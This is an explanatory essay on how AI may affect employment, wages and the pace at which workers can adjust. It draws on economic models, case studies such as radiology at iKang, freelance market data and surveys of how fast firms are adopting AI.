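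Restrepo is more optimistic than this suggests, because he finds that total wages would not fall below their level before any AI existed. If they did, a group of workers could do better by living without AI and producing as people did before. In the ten-task example, this floor is a tenth of a unit. But workers today are closer to the example's middle row, where machines have already raised their pay, so they could lose a great deal without reaching the floor. The argument also fails if AI companies can outbid the group for land or energy it needs, although Restrepo thinks AI would help increase the supply of these.

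The limit may be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the computers in the economy could perform about 10²¹, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI does not have to imitate a whole brain to do a job. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a person's brain uses the equivalent of billions.

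In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing will keep growing as he assumes, because chips are improving more slowly as their parts approach the size of atoms. They cite a 2024 estimate that even if the cost of computer vision halved every year, people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades. That estimate is already old for such a fast-changing technology. Their doubts about who would gain from AI are harder to dismiss. In Restrepo's model, workers receive the full value of what they add, but Thompson and colleagues note that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to prevent this.

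### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. The economist Luis Garicano thinks people who make such forecasts confuse tasks with jobs, because employers hire people to do combinations of tasks, and AI threatens a job only if an employer can cheaply separate the tasks AI does well from the rest.

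*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the tasks separate easily, AI takes over that task and the job shrinks. Workers then lose out unless demand for the product grows enough. If the tasks do not separate, AI helps the worker, who still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job* gives three reasons why the tasks in a job are hard to separate. First, customers' needs are often unpredictable. A simple call about a bill can turn into a difficult complaint, and passing it back and forth between AI and a person is inefficient. Second, doing one task can make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to a patient reads the scan more accurately. Third, when several contributors produce one result, clients and courts want a person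 to be responsible for it.

Travel agents show what happens when a job's tasks are easy to separate. Online booking took over the search for flights and hotels, and travel agencies now employ over 60 per cent fewer people than at their peak around 2000. Those who remained sold planning and advice, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average.

Radiology is the usual example of a job whose tasks stay together. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have approved more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review, yet the country is short of radiologists. Their average income reached $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works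 in Progress. The article attributes this partly to AI performing worse in hospitals than in tests, and partly to regulators and insurers being reluctant to accept scans that no doctor has read. Reading scans also takes up only about 30 per cent of radiologists' time, Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk.

iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 health-check centres, has since separated the tasks. It used to have two or three radiologists at each branch. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how AI now marks suspicious areas on every scan before a radiologist at one of 16 regional centres reviews it. The company still reads about 8 million images a year, but with 160 radiologists instead of 400, so each now reads about 50,000 instead of 20,000. The company estimates that AI halved reading time, which would explain a fall to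 about 200 radiologists. Centralising the work, keeping the more experienced readers and paying them for extra scans probably explain the rest.

iKang could do this because its radiologists mostly read scans of people having routine check-ups, and another doctor wrote the final report. Its number of scans also stayed the same, whereas hospitals have ageing patients who need more of them. The figures come from the company, and they do not show what happened to the 240 radiologists who left. The case supports Garicano's theory, and Jin Li helped to write both. But it weakens radiology as a reassuring example, because it shows that employers can reorganise work until the tasks do come apart.

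Garicano regards this as the main danger. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which he said that if AI makes it cheaper to coordinate separate tasks, little will be left of some jobs, and many more people will be able to do what remains. He still expects most careers to survive because they combine thinking with social or physical work, though he said there is little good research on which combinations will last.

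The need for someone to take responsibility may protect few jobs, because one accountant can sign for work that ten juniors used to prepare. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows in a model that protecting a combined job can preserve the senior job while eliminating the less expert one below it. That resembles what happened at iKang, and it would be consistent with the weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

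### New specialties and the value of expertise

David Autor's research on new job titles gives the best historical reason to expect new work. Korinek and Suh accept that new jobs will appear but think they will require old abilities in new combinations. A person who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, defines a goal, reads the result and decides whether to try again. If AI can already do each of these things, the new job title does not protect people from being replaced.

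Autor also argues, with Neil Thompson, that when AI changes a job without eliminating it, the effect on pay depends on which tasks machines take over. If they take the simple ones, the remaining work is more specialised, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. Rogé Karma's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* (2026), in The Atlantic, gives the example of accounting clerks after computers took over recording transactions and doing sums. If machines take the expert tasks, more people can do what remains and pay falls.

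Autor hopes that AI will let people with less training do some expert work, as a nurse might with the help of a diagnostic program. This could raise nurses' pay and lower doctors' pay, but nurses would gain only as long as the AI couldn't do the work without them.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people using the AI of late 2026 could do most of the work that 35 did on his staff. He tracked data and drafted reports as a junior member of staff in the 1990s, and he thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior economists, but not the chairman's job of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people. He has also built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours.

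Furman expects junior staff at another White House office, the National Economic Council, to be safer than some senior economists at his own, because the junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. This fits Garicano's view that the mix of tasks in a job matters more than how clever the work is. It also suggests that much expert analysis is no longer safe from automation. Furman's numbers are his own judgement, and nobody has tried running his office with ten people.

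Freelance work gives a broader test, because clients can quickly stop hiring people for tasks that AI does for them. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs that clients advertise on Upwork, an online marketplace, across 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, the share of advertisements changed as one would expect if AI were replacing freelancers, falling where people use ChatGPT heavily and rising where they use it less. Advertisements for content writing fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall, while those for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the market.

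Jobs that involve AI also had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other jobs in the same category and month. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, conclude that freelancers will keep a role in delivering finished products. However, the larger budgets may pay for more hours of work, and an advertised budget is not a freelancer's income. The study covers clients' spending only up to the middle of 2026, and AI that makes videos is improving, so AI may become able to do the work that freelancers have moved into.

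### Whether customers will pay for people

Some work may survive even if AI can do it, because customers want a person to do it. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that spending will shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what people are buying. His list of such jobs, as Garicano summarises it, includes nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs and live performers.

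Services that people want only from other people could support workers even with a small share of total spending. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises income to 1,000 and people spend a tenth of it on these services, workers receive about 100. Their pay would rise because only so many people can provide the services, much as haircuts became more expensive in Baumol's account. Workers would gain only if customers kept buying human services while machine versions became far cheaper, and if the owners of AI spent enough of their income on human services.

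Experiments have given mixed results on whether people value work more when a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated identical paintings and pieces of music lower when they were labelled as made by AI. But in *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers were willing to pay more for games designed by AI than for games designed by people. Telling them how much people had been involved made no difference, even when no one had been involved.

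The art studies label the same work as human-made or AI-made, so they isolate the preference for human work but don't test the effect of differences in quality. In the games experiment the AI product was better, and buyers did not care who had made it. This favours Restrepo, who asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a far more capable AI were always available. Neither kind of study tests services in which the customer spends time with a person. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work that no amount of computing can replace, because spectators want to watch people struggle and win. Few people can earn a living as athletes, so the outcome for most workers depends more on care and teaching.

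### Physical work and robots

Many care jobs also involve physical work. Korinek and Suh observe that seeing and walking over uneven ground feel easy to people but take machines a great deal of computing, which robotics researchers call Moravec's paradox. It explains why AI could write an economics paper before robots could reliably clean a hotel room. Korinek and Suh nevertheless expect advances in AI to improve robots, so that manual jobs would be automated after office jobs.

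Jobs for young home health aides have grown recently, which fits the idea that physical work still protects people from AI. The industrial robots that reduced factory employment mostly repeat fixed movements in places built for them, and a patient's home is much less predictable. This protection would not last if general-purpose robots became cheap, and it does not guarantee good pay. If office workers moved into care in large numbers, they would compete with existing care workers, as newcomers competed with the handloom weavers.

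### Bargaining power and policy

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that technology does not decide what happens to workers. In their 2024 Economic Policy Institute paper, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they blame slow wage growth in recent decades on political choices that weakened workers against employers, such as letting unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value. They think talk of AI distracts from this, and that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

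The German evidence on robots partly supports them, since factories there kept more of their workers and unions limited the job losses. Bargaining power also helps decide whether productivity gains go into wages, profits or shorter hours. But bargaining power probably does not explain everything, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the balance between lost and new tasks worsened after 1987, which would have reduced demand for labour under any policy.

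The argument applies best while employers still need people. A strike works because production stops without the strikers, and a minimum wage helps only workers whom employers still want to hire at that wage. If AI could do most work cheaply, both would be much less effective, and a higher minimum wage might speed up the replacement of workers.

Governments would then have to act through taxes, ownership or limits on AI. Korinek and Suh calculate that, in their 20-year scenario, a government trying to maximise wages would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would keep rising, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could produce. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing out what it earns.

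## Whether workers can move as fast as AI spreads

Even if AI leaves enough work for people to move to, they need time to make the move. American farming took more than a century to shrink from most of the country's jobs to almost none, so many farmers' children could choose another occupation before they started work. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed within about fifteen years, and weavers in their forties had fewer choices.

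### Past declines on one scale

Deming and colleagues find that farming's share of American jobs fell by 20 to 25 per cent a decade from 1880 until the 1970s. A 20 per cent fall would take an occupation from 40 per cent of all jobs to 32 per cent. The share of jobs in blue-collar work, such as production, construction and transport, has fallen by about 20 per cent a decade since 1970.

The shift of workers out of farming accelerated greatly, which the average does not show. In the table, the farming rows use Urquhart's series and the other rows use figures from Deming and colleagues.

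| Group | Period | Average fall in its share of jobs per decade (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1850–1900 | 10 |
| Farming | 1900–1940 | 17 |
| Farming | 1940–1967 | 37 |
| Blue-collar occupations | Since 1970 | 20 |
| Secretaries, typists and similar workers | 1990–2024 | 25 |
| All office and administrative support | 2002–2012 | 12 |
| All office and administrative support | 2012–2022 | 22 |
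| Retail sales | 2013–2023 | 25 |

Office and shop jobs were therefore declining about as fast as blue-collar jobs before ChatGPT could have had much effect. None of these groups has declined as fast as farming did after 1940.

Deming and colleagues also measure churn, the total change across all occupations. They sort jobs into 20 groups and add up the size of each group's change in share over a decade, whether it rose or fell. Between 2012 and 2022, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of all jobs and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, so these two groups added 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn.

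Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, and very low in the 1990s and from 2010 to 2019. From 2010 to 2022, however, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and it was slightly higher still when measured up to 2024. These last two periods probably exaggerate the acceleration because they are longer than a decade and include the pandemic. Churn also does not capture moves between regions, or show whether people changed occupation or younger workers replaced them.

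### How much decline retirement can absorb

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers spread evenly over a 45-year career. In ten years, 22 of them retire. If employers need 20 fewer workers by then, they can hire two young people and dismiss nobody. If they need 50 fewer, 28 people have to leave in mid-career even if employers hire no one. If employers cut those 50 jobs in five years instead, only 11 workers retire and 39 have to leave in mid-career.

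Retirement alone can shrink an occupation by at most about 20 per cent a decade. Occupations can shrink somewhat faster without dismissals, because people also quit for other reasons. When total employment is growing, an occupation's share of jobs also falls faster than its number of workers. But a factory that closes dismisses people of every age, so local losses can be severe even when the national decline is slow, as they were in places that competed with Chinese imports.

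When an occupation declines slowly, it hurts young people, who find fewer openings but can choose another trade before they have spent years in this one. Recent American data fit this pattern. In jobs exposed to AI, employers have mainly hired fewer young people and kept their older staff.

People who lose a job in mid-career or later usually lose more. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) used a January 2024 government survey of 1,425 Americans who had lost jobs.

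| Age | Typical pay in new job, as a percentage of old pay | Percentage who had left the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 95 | 4 |
| 35–54 | 92 | 6 |
| 55–67 | 74 | 18 |

The pay figures cover only people who had found work again. They also understate the loss, because they compare new pay with old pay and leave out any raises people would have had in their old jobs. The last column shows a single point in time, and some of the people it counts may return to work. But Levy Yeyati cites several earlier studies that found lasting earnings losses after a layoff, beginning with one by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan in 1993.

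### Who moves into the growing jobs

How fast people can move also depends on whether they can do the jobs that are growing. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the growth of American manufacturing occupations after 1900 with that of occupations using information technology after 1980, following the employment of men aged 16 to 64 for about forty years in each case.

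After 1900, manufacturing occupations grew quickly relative to others, and men over 30 moved into them nearly as readily as younger men. After 1980, relative pay in computer-related occupations rose within a decade, but their relative employment did not rise until after 2000. Nearly all of that growth came from men under 30, and the total shift was about half as large as the earlier shift into manufacturing.

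Pay in computer-related jobs rose before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted more of these workers than they could find. If employers had just been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment should both have risen slowly. The three economists attribute the shortage to the skills the jobs needed. They compared occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved, and found that factory jobs in 1900 resembled other jobs far more than computer-related jobs did in 1980. The comparison is less certain for 1900, because they had no detailed task data from that time and assumed that occupations had kept roughly the same ranking.

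*Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025) applies the finding to AI. People may be able to use chatbots with the skills they already have, in which case they would adjust quickly. If more advanced AI requires very different skills, the adjustment may have to wait for new generations of workers, as it did with computers.

People who lose their jobs to AI may also have to move into work that uses little of it, such as care. How quickly they can do so depends on how similar the new jobs are to their old ones. A bookkeeper who becomes a nurse has to learn almost everything and get a licence, and a 55-year-old has few working years left to earn back the cost of training.

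### Levy Yeyati's model of a fast transition

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, models what happens when the same amount of automation arrives sooner. In both of his main scenarios, AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of labour tasks, a tenth of which it has already taken over. Automating the rest displaces 31.5 per cent of the workforce. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again. It takes 14.6 years in one scenario and 4.4 in the other to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level.

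Displaced workers must retrain or otherwise adjust before they can take new jobs. This takes about nine or ten months when nobody has to wait, but at most 2.6 per cent of the country's workforce can finish each year. In the model, adjusting takes an average of about 1.2 years when 2 per cent of the workforce is trying to do it, and nearly four years when 10 per cent is.

Each waiting worker occasionally gets a chance to leave the labour force, for example by retiring or claiming disability insurance. More of them leave when the queue is long, and when many others have just finished retraining and pushed down wages in their new sector.

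| Outcome | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 per cent of final adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced at the peak (per cent of the workforce a year) | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good (per cent) | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| The same people as a percentage of the whole workforce | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Displaced workers who leave if retraining capacity is halved (per cent) | 24.4 | 45.3 |

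Fast adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, which could make up for the losses. Levy Yeyati calculates how much AI would have to raise labour productivity by the end of the transition for the fast path to break even. In terms of market output, the answer is 12.0 per cent. About 8.1 points of this make up for the lost work of people who leave for good, and 3.8 for the time others spend adjusting. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

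His welfare measure also counts the value of time outside work, which he sets at 58 per cent of the earnings people give up. Only 42 per cent of the first loss then remains, so the break-even gain is

0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 ≈ 7.2 per cent.

He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain: 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 per cent. Only the highest meets the welfare threshold, and none meets the output threshold. The two higher estimates rest on work the OECD published in 2024, before AI became as capable as it is now. The comparison is also uneven, because the outside estimates are not based on AI taking over 35 per cent of tasks. Technology that took over so much work would probably raise productivity by more than 1.4 per cent, or firms would have little reason to buy it. If AI took over only 25 per cent of tasks, the welfare threshold would fall to 3.8 per cent.

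In the slow scenario, each extra worker displaced at the peak costs the other people in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years for a worker displaced five years later. Firms pay none of this, so they have no reason to take the queue into account and may automate at the peak even when waiting would be better for the country.

Levy Yeyati calibrated the model, which means he chose its settings to match some existing data and then calculated the results. He set the slow scenario to give the 8 per cent exit rate found in the survey of displaced workers, so the 8 per cent is an input, and the 26 per cent depends on the model's assumptions about queues. Nobody has measured how many people the country can retrain or place in new work each year. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, far fewer than the millions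 a year that the model allows for. However, most people find new jobs without such a programme. With twice the assumed capacity, the welfare threshold falls to 3.4 per cent.

The baseline also assumes that the technology does not affect the sector that takes in displaced workers. If AI could do that sector's work too, the sector would need fewer of them, and more would probably give up looking for work. But the model also leaves out the extra spending that cheaper goods and higher incomes would bring to that sector. That spending would have the opposite effect, and it accounted for most of the job gains in Autor and Salomons's estimates.

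### Where faster change creates jobs faster

Bessen found that demand decides whether higher productivity adds or removes jobs, which suggests a reply to the case for slowing the spread of AI. Where higher productivity adds jobs, a faster rise adds them sooner. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, a 10 per cent rise in output per worker adds about 5 per cent to an industry's jobs. If the rise takes two years instead of ten, the industry adds about 2.5 per cent a year instead of 0.5. Many of the new jobs resemble the old ones, so fewer people have to wait for retraining.

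At an elasticity of 0.5, the same rise removes about 5 per cent of jobs. Retirements could easily cover that loss over ten years, but over two years they would cover only about 4.4 per cent of jobs, even if employers hired nobody. Speed helps workers in some industries and harms them in others, and Bessen's reply still depends on people doing the extra work.

Arab News' *Ignore the doomsayers*, an opinion article, also argues against slowing adoption. It reports that AI has increased demand for labour even in accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work, and that the main risk for workers is losing out to people at other firms that use AI. Someone who loses a job this way may find the same kind of work at a growing firm without retraining, but rapid adoption concentrates these losses in a shorter time.

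### How fast firms are adopting AI

Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is about how fast AI will spread. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate*, the most alarmed commentators expect firms to adopt AI with little difficulty, while more patient ones expect errors and the work of reorganising to slow adoption.

Earlier technologies often took decades to spread. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but electricity did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until the early 1920s, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories to use it. Deming's essay *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* (Forked Lightning) cites research finding that 166 countries adopted new technologies about 45 years after their invention on average, though the delay has shortened over time. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*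 (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which replacing all cognitive labour raises total output by 19 per cent, and expects changes of that size to take a few decades.

AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of Census Bureau data, shows that the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. On an S-shaped curve like Levy Yeyati's, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. Here it rose from

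17.3 ÷ 82.7 ≈ 0.21 to 24.6 ÷ 75.4 ≈ 0.33

in under eleven months. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 per cent of businesses would take about nine years. Larger firms are moving faster. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, finds that among firms with at least 250 employees the share rose from about 30 to 41 per cent between late January and early October 2026, which implies a little over six years. Both figures fall between Levy Yeyati's two speeds. But they extrapolate from less than a year of data and assume that every business will eventually use AI.

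Other measures give much higher levels of use because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers. Jeffrey Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That estimate is based on corporate spending data from Ramp, whose customers may not be typical.

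Firms can also use AI without replacing workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three, or a little over 0.2 per cent a year. Even in Levy Yeyati's slow scenario, AI displaces 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year at the peak, though that figure counts everyone displaced and the executives' figure is a net change.

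Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025, over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. Their forecasts of job cuts are harder to trust, because firms do not always cut jobs when they adopt a technology. If American firms again wait for a recession to cut jobs, many workers could lose their jobs at once even if AI spreads gradually.
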